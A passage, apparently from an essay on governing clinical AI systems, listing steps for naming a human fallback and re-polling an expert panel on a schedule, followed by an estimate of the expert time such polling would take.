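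5. **Name the fallback.** The developer says who takes over, how soon, and what happens to the patient in the meantime. Legion's system, for example, must pass a request to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidality, mania or pregnancy.
6. **Poll the panel again on a schedule.** If agreement falls below the threshold, the system loses its permission to act on that type of case. Fox and colleagues followed up the survey of ethics consultants, and Novack repeated Oken's questionnaire, but neither was on a schedule and no machine's permission depended on the result.

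The third step would take the most work, but the amount is reasonable for short descriptions. If 29 experts each spent three minutes on each of 200 types of case, the poll would take ten hours per expert, or 290 hours in total. But at 45 minutes each, 200 full research applications would take every committee on the panel 150 hours, which is more than three years of its monthly four-hour meetings. A developer in that field would have to use far fewer cases, or ask the panel about single features, such as opt-out consent, instead of whole applications.
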